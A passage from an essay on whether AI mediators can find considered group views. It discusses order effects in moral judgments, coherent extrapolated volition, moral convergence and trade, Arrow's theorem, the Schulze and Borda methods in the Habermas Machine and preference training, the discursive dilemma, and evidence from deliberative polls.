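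| Participants and cases | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors who specialise in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

Philosophers were no less affected than the comparison group. The ethicists' larger swing could be chance, since there were only 99 of them and the difference from other philosophers was not statistically significant. But there was no sign that specialising in ethics helped. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem.

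The researchers asked half of the participants to reflect by thinking of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, typically 98 seconds for the first case compared with 49, but the order affected their answers just as much.

The study also included a choice made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. In cases like this, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32% did when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. Anyone looking for the inner rational agent would struggle to say which figure is closer to what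 philosophers really prefer. One defence of the participants is that "200 people will be saved" might mean "at least 200", which would make the certain option look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts would know the numbers are meant to be exact. They add that if the defence were right, the effect should have been as strong in the second case people saw as in the first, which it was not.

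Philosophers used to hope that training would protect them from the biases found in laypeople, a view called the "expertise defence". *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed order effects among experts.

These results are strong evidence that judgments of single cases are unstable, but weaker evidence that reflection has several endpoints. People who rated Switch first had not yet seen Push, so the two groups had different things in mind when they answered. The toy model concerns what a person thinks after she has heard everything. The closest test of that is what participants said about general principles after judging both cases. One question asked about the doctrine of double effect, the view that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers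 endorsed it if they had seen Switch first, and 46% if they had seen Push first. In the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect did not reappear, but the researchers note that too few participants were in conditions like those of the first study for a proper comparison.

Which case the philosophers had seen, though irrelevant, still influenced their principles. Of those who had seen Drop, 32% said that harming one person to help others is better when done face to face, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. But a minute or two of thought about a boxcar is much less reflection than a weekend of argument, and even a weekend wouldn't give people full information. A more informative study would let people revise all their answers at the end, then bring them back a month later to see whether the two groups' answers had converged.

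### Claims that hold on every path

If reflection does have several endpoints, they may still have something in common. Suppose a resident could reach any of three considered views on the voting age, depending on whom she talks to first:

| Whom she hears first | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 16-year-old taxpayer | 16 for all elections | Local, with lessons | Local, without lessons | Keep 18 |
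| A teacher | Local, with lessons | Keep 18 | Local, without lessons | 16 for all elections |
| A sceptical parent | Keep 18 | Local, with lessons | Local, without lessons | 16 for all elections |

There is no fact about which option she would favour on reflection, but on every path she prefers local votes with lessons to local votes without them. Of the six comparisons between two options, this is the only one that comes out the same on all three paths, and it is enough to show that local votes without lessons can't be her best choice. If the town adopted them when it could have afforded the lessons, it would be making a mistake by her standards, whichever path her thinking had taken. Carlsmith similarly argues that his own possible selves may disagree about a great deal, but that none he finds remotely plausible would devote its life to eating bricks.

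How many comparisons hold depends on which paths count as reasonable. With only the teacher and the parent, four more would hold. If the list includes a path on which a skilled speaker convinces the resident that lessons on government are propaganda, even the comparison about lessons fails. Excluding that speaker takes a judgment about what makes persuasion legitimate, so Carlsmith's problem returns. It is milder here because people who could never agree on the single best way to reflect can often agree that some ways are bad.

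The remaining comparisons are open. They have no existing answer for the resident to discover, so she has to make up her mind about them. Organisers who want to report considered views should therefore keep these open questions separate from the settled ones. If they vary the order of the arguments between groups, they should report the results for each order separately, because an average would hide the difference. In the toy case, the two orders end at 0.375 and 0.625, which average to 0.5, where everyone started. An official who saw only the average would conclude that the arguments had changed nothing, even though half the residents had moved to one side and half to the other.

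## Would different people agree if they all reflected?

Even if each resident could work out her considered view on the voting age, the residents might still disagree. An AI mediator can state a position they would all accept on reflection only if one exists. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do, faces the same problem with all of humanity.

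### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred has chosen A, but in a clear sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. One extra fact is enough to work it out. For harder questions, the AI would model how each living person's wishes would change if people:

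- knew more;
- thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better;
- were more like the people they wish they were (if Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, his volition leaves out the plan);
- had grown up further together, since people shape one another's views.

The objections to ideal advisers apply to all these models. Yudkowsky allows for some of the objections by having the AI track how uncertain its results are. A person's volition has "spread" where the AI can't predict it, as with the resident whose view depends on whom she hears first. It has "muddle" where it is inconsistent. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find her own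 volition incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky counts wishes as coherent when many people's volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few others strongly disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific future. Before he finished the paper, though, he began to doubt that such rules should be fixed at the start, since people could then find it too hard to replace them with better ones.

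Where wishes conflict, the AI should mostly not intervene. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account, gives an example in which nearly everyone might want to avoid being killed by an AI that makes paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should then stop the paperclip maker and leave the toppings alone. If it found no agreement on anything, its designers should suspect that they had defined volition badly. But in 2004 Yudkowsky accepted that humanity may not want anything in this sense, and insisted that the AI must not force an answer.

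In CEV, the AI predicts the result of reflection that nobody has carried out. Real deliberators can reject an argument, or hear a conclusion and say that it isn't theirs. Yudkowsky thought this mattered a great deal between humans. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over his protests. He also wrote that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that people should go on working out their own philosophies. So his proposal gives an AI mediator no licence to overrule a resident who votes against its draft. (The AI researcher Jan Leike has made a less ambitious proposal, in which a model predicts what real deliberators would conclude.)

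### Agreeing on the method first

People might accept CEV without expecting to agree on much else. Arbital compares them to two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's estimate, but both could accept one that works out the mass from evidence.

The comparison works because both scientists believe there is one mass to find. Arbital concedes that people probably don't all have the same moral question in mind, so they could accept the method and still expect their extrapolated wishes to differ. They would also have to agree on whose wishes count. A reader's comment on the page lists options such as equal weight for everyone alive, weight according to current influence, or equal weight for everyone who has ever lived. A town deliberating about the voting age has a small version of this problem, because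 it has to decide whether 16-year-olds may take part.

### Reasons to expect agreement

Many moral disputes are partly about facts. *Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) gives the example of two people who may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disputes come from mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise once someone pointed them out. Better information and more careful thought should reduce both kinds of dispute.

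Yudkowsky also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, while goodwill adds up. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well. If reflection weakens hatred, people's wishes should become more compatible. This seems right, but a teacher and a campaigner can both wish 16-year-olds well and still disagree about whether to give them the vote.

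There may also be moral truths that people can discover through reflection. If so, people who started with very different values would come closer together as they reflected, because they would be discovering the same truths.

The experiments offer only a little support for any of this. Deliberation brought the two parties closer together in Dallas but moved the two Colorado cities further apart, and neither study lasted long enough to show much about where people's views would end up if they kept reflecting.

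### Reasons to expect disagreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that, even under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about.

They think that today's moral agreement is weak evidence that people would agree after reflection. People with very different ultimate values all favour health and wealth, because these are useful for almost anything. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a new hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which the second would consider close to worthless.

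Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A survey today would find that they agree with other Americans about polygamy, but independent reflection would not be the main reason. Moral progress is also hard to use as evidence, because people judge it by the values they happened to inherit.

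Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that no one has done much moral reflection. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together whichever way they go. If they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from a weekend's deliberation, but the analogy assumes flat ground. In a steep valley, both walkers might end up at the same river, so the argument depends on whether anything pulls people's views towards the same place.

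### If there are moral truths, and if there are not

According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Realists have more reason to expect shared beliefs, because people could come to agree by recognizing these truths. But people may be unable to find a truth that exists, and those who start with the same bias may agree on a falsehood.

Even if people found the moral truth, they might not act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the truth would probably strike most people as strange, and they consider two views of moral motivation. If believing that something is right necessarily motivates a person, she may prefer not to find out, as people sometimes avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity. If belief need not motivate her, she may accept that she should give and still keep the money. On either view, realism makes people more likely to agree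 about what is right, but less likely to already want to do it.

Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, the view that what is right depends on a person's own preferences, perhaps after some process of improvement. Acting morally is then much closer to what a person already wants, but different people have less reason to reach the same view. Even two people who had become classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. They would also need to reflect in the same way, for example by giving simple theories the same weight relative to strong intuitions.

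Humans have similar brains and needs, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this similarity is far too weak to lead humans to similar views on reflection if aliens would not reach them too. They compare such convergence to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. They think it more likely either that almost nobody would converge or that something in the world would draw many humans, aliens and AI systems to the same views.

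The argument requires such precise agreement because it is about the best use of whole galaxies, where a small difference in values could deprive one side of nearly everything it cares about. A town choosing among four options for the voting age needs much less precision. Residents whose ideal worlds have little in common may all prefer local votes with lessons to local votes without them. So the argument is strong against a shared ideal but much weaker against shared judgments about particular policies. A realist can therefore expect lasting disagreement because the truth is hard to find, while an anti-realist can expect a good deal of practical agreement because people have similar needs.

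### What philosophers disagree about

Professional philosophers have spent more time than most people examining their moral views, so their opinions give some evidence of where trained reflection leads. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a survey from 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed it. The table gives the shares who accepted or leaned towards each view:

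| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Are there moral truths? | Realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1% |
| Which ethical theory is right? | Virtue ethics (character) 37.0%, deontology (duties) 32.1%, consequentialism (outcomes) 30.6% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals and animal products? | Both 48.0%, only animal products 26.5%, neither 18.4% |
| Should you push a man off a bridge to save five others? | No 56.0%, yes 22.0% |

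Some respondents chose more than one ethical theory, and the remaining answers included undecided and alternative views. Specialists in normative ethics (the study of what people ought to do) were only slightly more likely to favour vegetarianism or veganism than respondents overall (48.7% compared with 44.9%). Chalmers has argued more generally that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth" on philosophy's big questions, according to *David Chalmers argument junkie* in The Philosophers' Magazine.

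This is real evidence that years of training and argument can leave deep disagreements in place, but it is limited evidence about what would happen after ideal reflection. Only 23% of the philosophers completed the survey, and Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge a bias towards questions from analytic and English-language philosophy. A survey of questions philosophers still dispute will also find more disagreement than a survey of all moral questions would. It had no question about whether slavery is wrong, presumably because nearly everyone would have given the same answer. Philosophers also have a professional incentive to defend distinctive positions, and the order effects in the trolley studies suggest that even their considered judgments fall well short of ideal ones.

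The split over ethical theories is also weak evidence about whether realism is true. Most respondents were realists, and they can consistently think that many of their colleagues are mistaken. People who disagree about theory may also agree in practice, since a consequentialist and a deontologist may both refuse to push the man.

### Trade without agreement

People who will never share the same values may still be able to make a deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill have more hope for this than for widespread agreement. In their example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Both think the world is better as a result, and neither has changed their mind. On the largest scale, people with common-sense values could have the Milky Way, while those who want as much total wellbeing as possible could use the other galaxies.

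Such deals work best between people who care about different things. Two people who both care most about worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Sometimes a single arrangement can satisfy both sides. For example, a very happy and very wise society would please people who value only happiness and people who mainly value wisdom.

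*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that trade can also be better than a fight that either side might lose. Suppose two camps in the town face a referendum on the voting age. Each values a win at 10, a loss at 0, and a compromise of local votes with lessons at 7. If each has an even chance of winning, the referendum is worth 5 to each camp, so both should take the compromise. If one camp has an 80% chance, the referendum is worth 8 to it and 2 to the other. The stronger camp will then turn down the compromise unless the other offers something more, such as a later start date. The terms of a bargain therefore depend on each side's power as well as on what it values.

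Threats are a more serious danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can demand money from him by threatening to mistreat some. Whether or not he pays, Bob may well think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a few threats that people carry out could destroy much of the value that trade creates. They also warn that majority rule can block good trades, because a majority may ban something that matters little to them but a lot to a minority.

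An AI mediator could suggest trades, as the mediators in Hale and Gratch's experiment did. But it would need to know how much each person cares about each issue, which rankings alone don't show. It should also tell participants when its statement is a bargain. Both camps could sincerely approve the local compromise while neither thinks it is the right policy. An official who mistook it for a shared conviction would be surprised when the stronger camp reopened the question.

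### Agreement that goes less deep

Rawls made a similar point in *Political Liberalism* (1993). A truce between rivals, such as toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, lasts only as long as neither side can win. Rawls called this a modus vivendi. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons drawn from their own outlook. A believer may support religious freedom because they think forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because they think people should run their own lives. Each would still support it after their side gained power. Rawls meant the idea to apply only to the basic terms of political life, and only to people willing to offer others fair terms. A town might reach such a consensus on the right to campaign for either side, but a voting age of exactly 16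 is probably too specific.

Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people can settle a particular case without agreeing on why. One resident may support local votes with lessons because taxpayers deserve a say, another because voting is a habit people form early, and a third because it will prevent votes in all elections. They don't have to attack one another's deepest beliefs, and Sunstein thinks judges often work this way for good reason. But the agreement offers little guidance for the next case. If somebody proposes votes at 15, the resident who cares about taxpayers may say yes, and the one who wanted to prevent further change will say no.

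In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer argue that people who want different outcomes can still agree on which values are legitimate, which factual beliefs are credible and which options deserve consideration. They call this meta-consensus. For example, a parent who wants to keep the voting age at 18 may grant that young taxpayers have a legitimate complaint and that local votes are a serious option. The residents can then vote without either side regarding the other as foolish or wicked. Tessler and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean accepting a result because the process was fair.

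### What a deliberation system could detect

Sunstein's kind of agreement is the easiest to find. Finding it requires people's ratings of a proposal and their reasons, and the Habermas Machine already collects rankings and written opinions. If residents approve the same proposal for different reasons, a language model could sort the reasons into groups, and residents could check whether theirs are in the right one. Polis votes don't come with reasons, so they can't show whether people agree for different ones. Organizers would also have to check that residents understand the proposal in the same way, for instance by asking what should happen if the school lessons lose their funding. Otherwise, vague wording could be mistaken for agreement.

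To detect meta-consensus, a system would have to ask people more than how they vote on a statement. A vote against it doesn't show whether the voter thinks the view is reasonable but rejects it, or thinks nobody should take it seriously. A slate of opposing statements would be a good starting point, because the system could ask each resident which of the statements she disagrees with express legitimate concerns, and which options she could live with. Some people would say yes just to be polite. It might be more revealing to ask which statements the town should include in a leaflet for every household, since choosing an opposing statement would mean giving space to an argument she hopes will lose.

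An overlapping consensus is much harder to detect. A resident could explain in an interview how her religion or philosophy supports a principle, but her answers wouldn't show whether she would keep to it once her side could ignore it, and she may not know either. If an election later put her side in charge of the council, the town could ask her again and check whether the new majority still protects its opponents' right to campaign.

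## Can sincere, considered views combine into a result that few would endorse?

Suppose each resident has thought carefully about the voting age and honestly reports her view, and the AI mediator perfectly predicts how each resident would rank its drafts. Most residents could still prefer an alternative to the group statement, or the statement's reasons could contradict its conclusion. These failures come from the way views are combined, so they can happen even if no person or model makes a mistake.

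### Majorities that go in a circle

Imagine that nine residents rank three drafts like this:

| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A: 16 for local elections | B: keep 18 | C: 16 for all elections |
| 3 | B: keep 18 | C: 16 for all elections | A: 16 for local elections |
| 2 | C: 16 for all elections | A: 16 for local elections | B: keep 18 |

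The three residents in the middle row think two different voting ages would confuse people, so if the age has to change, they would rather change it everywhere. All three rankings are reasonable, but majorities prefer A to B (six to three), B to C (seven to two), and C to A (five to four). This is a majority cycle, which the French mathematician Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Whichever draft the town adopts, most residents would prefer a specific alternative.

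In a cycle, whoever sets the order of votes can decide the result. If the chair first puts A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If she starts with B against C, A wins in the end, and if she starts with C against A, B does.

How often this happens depends on how people's rankings are distributed. If three people each pick one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, the chance of a cycle is one in 18. List (2017) explains in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* that random rankings like these are the worst case, and that with them a cycle becomes more likely as the number of voters and options grows. In a large electorate, a slight tilt towards some rankings usually pushes the chance towards zero. Several studies also suggest that cycles are rare in practice.

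This is reassuring about national votes, but less so about the Habermas Machine's simulated elections, which rank 16 drafts for a group of about five. The result about large electorates doesn't cover such small groups, and having more drafts creates more possible cycles. But one model wrote all the drafts from the same few opinions, so they may differ in only one or two ways, which would make cycles less likely. Tessler and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could count how often participants' own rankings formed a cycle.

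### Arrow's theorem

A different voting rule can break a cycle, but it will have some other fault. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow set out conditions that a rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking should meet:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- Its result is always a proper ranking, without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
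- The group's order between two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No single person always gets her way.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Pairwise majority voting fails the second, as the example of the nine residents shows. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking, always produces an order, sometimes with ties, but it fails the fourth.

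With only two options, majority rule meets all five of Arrow's conditions. The last vote in the Habermas Machine therefore avoids Arrow's problem, because it is between only the best initial statement and the best revised one. The difficulty arises earlier, in narrowing dozens of drafts to those two.

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that results like Arrow's undermine the idea of a "will of the people". List reports that fewer theorists now accept this conclusion, partly because it can be reasonable to relax some of the conditions, and partly because people can supply more than rankings. He still thinks it is hard to contest that no single rule is best everywhere. A statement that opens with "We believe" therefore depends partly on the residents' views and partly on somebody's choice of rule.

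### The draft that nobody wrote

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, resolves a cycle by overriding its weakest majority. It first finds the majority winner of each pair and the size of that majority. It then looks for chains of wins. If A beats B and B beats C, for example, there is a chain from A to C. A chain is as strong as its smallest majority. One draft ranks above another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest chain back.

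| Pair | Strongest chain from the first to the second | Strongest chain back |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A beats B: 6 | B beats C (7), C beats A (5): 5 |
| A and C | A beats B (6), B beats C (7): 6 | C beats A: 5 |
| B and C | B beats C: 7 | C beats A (5), A beats B (6): 5 |

A ranks above both other drafts, so the group statement supports 16 for local elections. The method overrides the five residents who prefer C to A, because theirs is the smallest majority in the cycle.

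Now suppose the model never writes B, the draft that keeps the age at 18. Only A and C remain, and C wins by five votes to four. The residents have the same opinions as before and the predictions are still perfect, but the group statement now calls for 16 in all elections. Seven of the nine residents would rather have kept 18, and would have rejected the statement if the model had included that option.

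This is closely related to the failure of Arrow's fourth condition, which keeps the list of options fixed and changes what people think of them. If B stayed on the list but everyone moved it to last place, C would also beat A, although nobody had changed how they ranked A against C.

Candidates in a public election usually put themselves forward, and a party that thinks its view has been ignored can enter a candidate. In the Habermas Machine's simulated election, the generative model writes the candidate statements. A model trained to write agreeable compromises might well leave out a blunt statement in favour of the status quo, since one would rarely win. But a draft can affect the result without winning, as B does here.

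Tessler and colleagues recommend that the set of drafts represent each view in proportion to how many people hold it. That would help here, because three of the nine residents put B first. They suggest measuring coverage with the numerical method they used to estimate minority influence, but warn that it is imperfect because good common ground often involves a framing that none of the original opinions contained. Leaving out a draft with such a framing could also change the winner.

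Some checks would be easy. The system could always include the status quo and let residents add their own drafts. It could also recount the votes with each losing draft removed in turn, then generate a fresh batch and count again with both batches together. If the winner changes, the residents should see the close alternatives before they approve anything. These checks can't prove that nothing is missing. The guarantee for slates covers unwritten statements, but it doesn't help to choose a single statement.

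### What preference training adds up

The usual way of training chat assistants on human preferences also combines many people's rankings, though developers seldom call it voting. People compare pairs of answers, and a model learns one score for each answer, typically with the same Bradley-Terry formula that the Habermas Machine uses to predict rankings. The Habermas Machine predicts a separate ranking for each person, but the usual method pools everyone's comparisons as if they came from one person who is sometimes inconsistent.

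Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this pooling implicitly applies the Borda count. When people compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting model predicts as many wins for each answer as that answer actually had. Answers with more wins therefore get higher scores, and an answer's total wins are its Borda points.

If each of the nine residents compares all three pairs, A and B each win ten comparisons and C wins seven. The model therefore gives A and B the same score and predicts that people will split evenly between them, although six of the nine prefer A. It also predicts that 61% will prefer A to C, when only 44% do. No set of single scores could get all three pairs right, because scores put the answers in order, while the majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

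The result also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. If they asked for twice as many comparisons between B and C, B would move ahead of A without anyone changing their mind. Even without a cycle, an answer that most people put first can lose, as "keep 18" did under the Borda count in the earlier seven-voter example.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative that keeps the pairwise preferences instead of reducing them to scores. The system looks for a way of answering, possibly a random mixture of answers, that no other would beat on average. In its simplest form, for the nine residents, it would give A five times in nine, C three times and B once. People would be evenly split between this mixture and any one of the three drafts. That might be acceptable for a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times.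 A town needs one voting age, so it would have to draw lots, and whichever draft it drew, most residents would prefer one of the others.

### Majorities for the reasons and against the conclusion

So far the residents have only ranked whole statements. A group that has deliberated usually wants to give its reasons too, and this brings a second problem. Suppose three residents agree that the town should support votes at 16 if, and only if, 16-year-olds know enough about politics and would vote free of pressure from their parents. They judge these questions differently:

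| | Do they know enough? | Are they free of pressure? | Should the age be 16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, where a defendant may be liable if the judges vote on each legal issue but not if they vote directly on the verdict. The pattern is now called the discursive dilemma.

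*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker example. Three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so every claim has a two-to-one majority. If the group votes on each claim and then applies the agreed rule, it will give up the pay rise, even though all three employees oppose giving it up.

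List and Pettit prove that the problem is not limited to majority voting. They consider any procedure that turns individual judgments on connected claims into group judgments and meets three conditions: it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, gives everyone the same weight, and treats all claims alike, so that the group's answer on each claim depends only on who accepts that claim, in the same way for every claim. No such procedure can guarantee a set of group judgments that covers every claim, contains no contradiction and includes everything that follows from it. The proof needs only two people and two independent claims, along with the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. In a companion paper with the same main title, *Aggregating sets of judgments*, they explain that their theorem is related to Arrow's but neither follows trivially from the other.

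### What this means for a statement with reasons

The Habermas Machine avoids open contradiction because people rank whole drafts, and a language model can make each draft consistent. But the reasons in the winning draft may have little support. Among these three residents, "We would keep 18, because parents would put pressure on young voters" might win because Tom and Lena both want to keep the voting age at 18, even though Priya and Lena both reject the reason. If an official responded by introducing strict secrecy for young voters, she would satisfy Tom, but Lena would oppose lowering the age as much as before.

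A more accurate statement would be "Most of us would keep 18, but we disagree about why", followed by the two reasons and who holds them. This is what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. It is less tidy, but it shows the official two separate objections, and that answering either one would create a majority for votes at 16. To write it, the mediator would have to ask people about each reason separately as well as about the whole statement.

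Systems that hold a separate vote on each short claim, as Polis does, are more prone to the dilemma because nobody has to approve the whole set. The dilemma can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When they vote in September on whether to cut other spending, their earlier votes constrain the answer. An AI mediator that treated each consultation as a fresh start could produce three popular statements that no single budget could satisfy.

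List and Pettit describe several ways for a group to stay consistent, all of which require it to give something up. One is to vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows, but people then have to agree on which claims are the premises. A resident may be more certain that 16-year-olds shouldn't vote than of any argument about it, so she would take a conclusion she rejects as a sign that one of the premises was wrong. The employees' example also shows how unpopular the result can be.

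A group can instead endorse only claims with very broad support. With k connected claims, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the members to accept each one rules out contradictions. For three claims, that means more than two thirds, or four people in a group of five. With five or more claims, all five people have to agree. The method suits a short statement of common ground but leaves most disputed questions unanswered.

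A third option is to give one person the power to settle conflicts, perhaps with a right of appeal. An AI mediator already has some of this power, because it chooses which reasons go together in each draft. Participants can reject its choices, but only in favour of other drafts it wrote.

The last option is for people's views to come closer together, though they don't have to become the same. Suppose the residents can stand in a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority view on each claim is then the middle person's view, so the majority's views are consistent because hers are. Priya, Tom and Lena can't form such a line.

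### How deliberation could help

Dryzek and List argued in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003) that deliberation can bring about conditions in which collective choice makes sense. The condition theorists discuss most is single-peakedness, which means that the options can be arranged on a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that, if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

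The voting-age options fall naturally on a line from keeping 18, through local elections, to all elections. Six of the nine residents have rankings that fit this line, but the other three put the middle option last. Suppose that after a discussion these three see the question as how far to go, and rank keeping 18 first, local elections second and all elections third. The local option now beats keeping 18 by six to three and all elections by seven to two, so there is no cycle. It would still win if the model failed to write either of the other drafts.

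List breaks this process into three steps. People first agree on the dimension along which they disagree, then on where the options lie along it, and finally each person works out their own position on it. They needn't agree on which option is best.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why the three residents changed their rankings. They may have learned that areas with two voting ages have had little trouble explaining them. Or the moderator may have drawn a line on the board and asked everyone where they stood on it, so the worry about confusion never came up again. The cycle disappears in both cases, but in the second case a legitimate objection disappears too. Preferences that fit on one line are therefore weak evidence of good deliberation unless somebody checks what happened to the concerns that didn't fit.

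Aldred (2004), in a comment also called *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, accepts part of Dryzek and List's case. But List names him among the critics who object that single-peakedness is a demanding condition, since many issues involve more than one dimension. List answers that weaker patterns also prevent cycles. For example, it is enough that in every set of three options there is one that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. He is right, but it is harder to explain why deliberation would produce such a pattern than why it would produce single-peakedness.

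Deliberation also has an impossibility theorem, which List proved in 2011. He treated a discussion as a process that turns people's earlier rankings into later ones, and required it to have a few modest properties. For example, it must preserve unanimous agreement, and how people rank two options afterward must depend only on how everyone ranked those two before. With more than two options, the only process with all the properties is one in which nobody changes their mind. List considers the requirement about pairs of options too strict, because what people think of a third option can be a good reason to reconsider the first two. But without it, participants may be able to influence the discussion by misreporting their views.

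### Evidence from nine deliberative polls

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested the idea on nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues. For each issue they looked for the line that fitted the most participants' rankings, and calculated the share of participants who fitted it. They did this before and after deliberation:

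| Public attention to the issue | Examples | Number of issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Electricity policies in Texas | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | Broader goals for electricity in Texas | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | The British monarchy, an Australian republic | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because with fewer options more people fit some line by chance. With three options and no ties, at least two thirds of people always do. But the pattern remained when the researchers roughly adjusted for this. The biggest change, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on the question of how towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share tax revenue. Its four options formed an obvious scale, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

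On nine of the 13 issues, people's first choices were more spread out after deliberation than before, so they did not simply come to agree. An experiment within the New Haven poll also suggests that the discussions caused the change. Half of the participants discussed tax revenue first and half discussed the local airport first. On tax revenue, most of the change in each group came while that group was discussing it.

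The researchers also divided participants by how well they answered factual questions at the end. The share who fitted the line rose by 0.147 on average among the better informed and by 0.052 among the rest. On the three prominent issues, it rose by 0.081 among the better informed but fell by 0.106 among the rest. The difference suggests that people were not just copying the rankings of politicians they trust, as Aldred had suspected they were. But it is not conclusive, because people who know more about politics may also be better at following their party.

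The voting age is probably more like the Australian republic than Texas electricity, at least in the UK, where the government has announced a change. So a town should not count on a weekend's discussion to get residents to rank the options along a shared scale.

A more basic reason for caution is that, on each of the 13 issues, one option already beat or tied with every other before deliberation, so there was no cycle at the top for deliberation to remove. The same was true afterwards, although a different option came first on eight of the issues. In these polls, at least, deliberation mattered much more by changing what people wanted than by making their preferences easier to combine.

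Deliberation may even create the problem. In computer simulations, Rafiee Rad and Roy (*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness and Coherent Aggregation*, 2021) found that deliberation can produce irrational group preferences when participants give too much weight to their own opinions.

### Simulated deliberation before a vote

Mehra, Sreenivas and Larson (2023), in *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections*, simulated elections in which 80 majority and 20 minority voters choose five winners from 50 candidates, with each voter approving about ten. Before voting, they talk in groups. A listener moves her rating of a candidate towards a speaker's if the two ratings are close enough, and she gives speakers from her own side at least as much weight as those from the other side.

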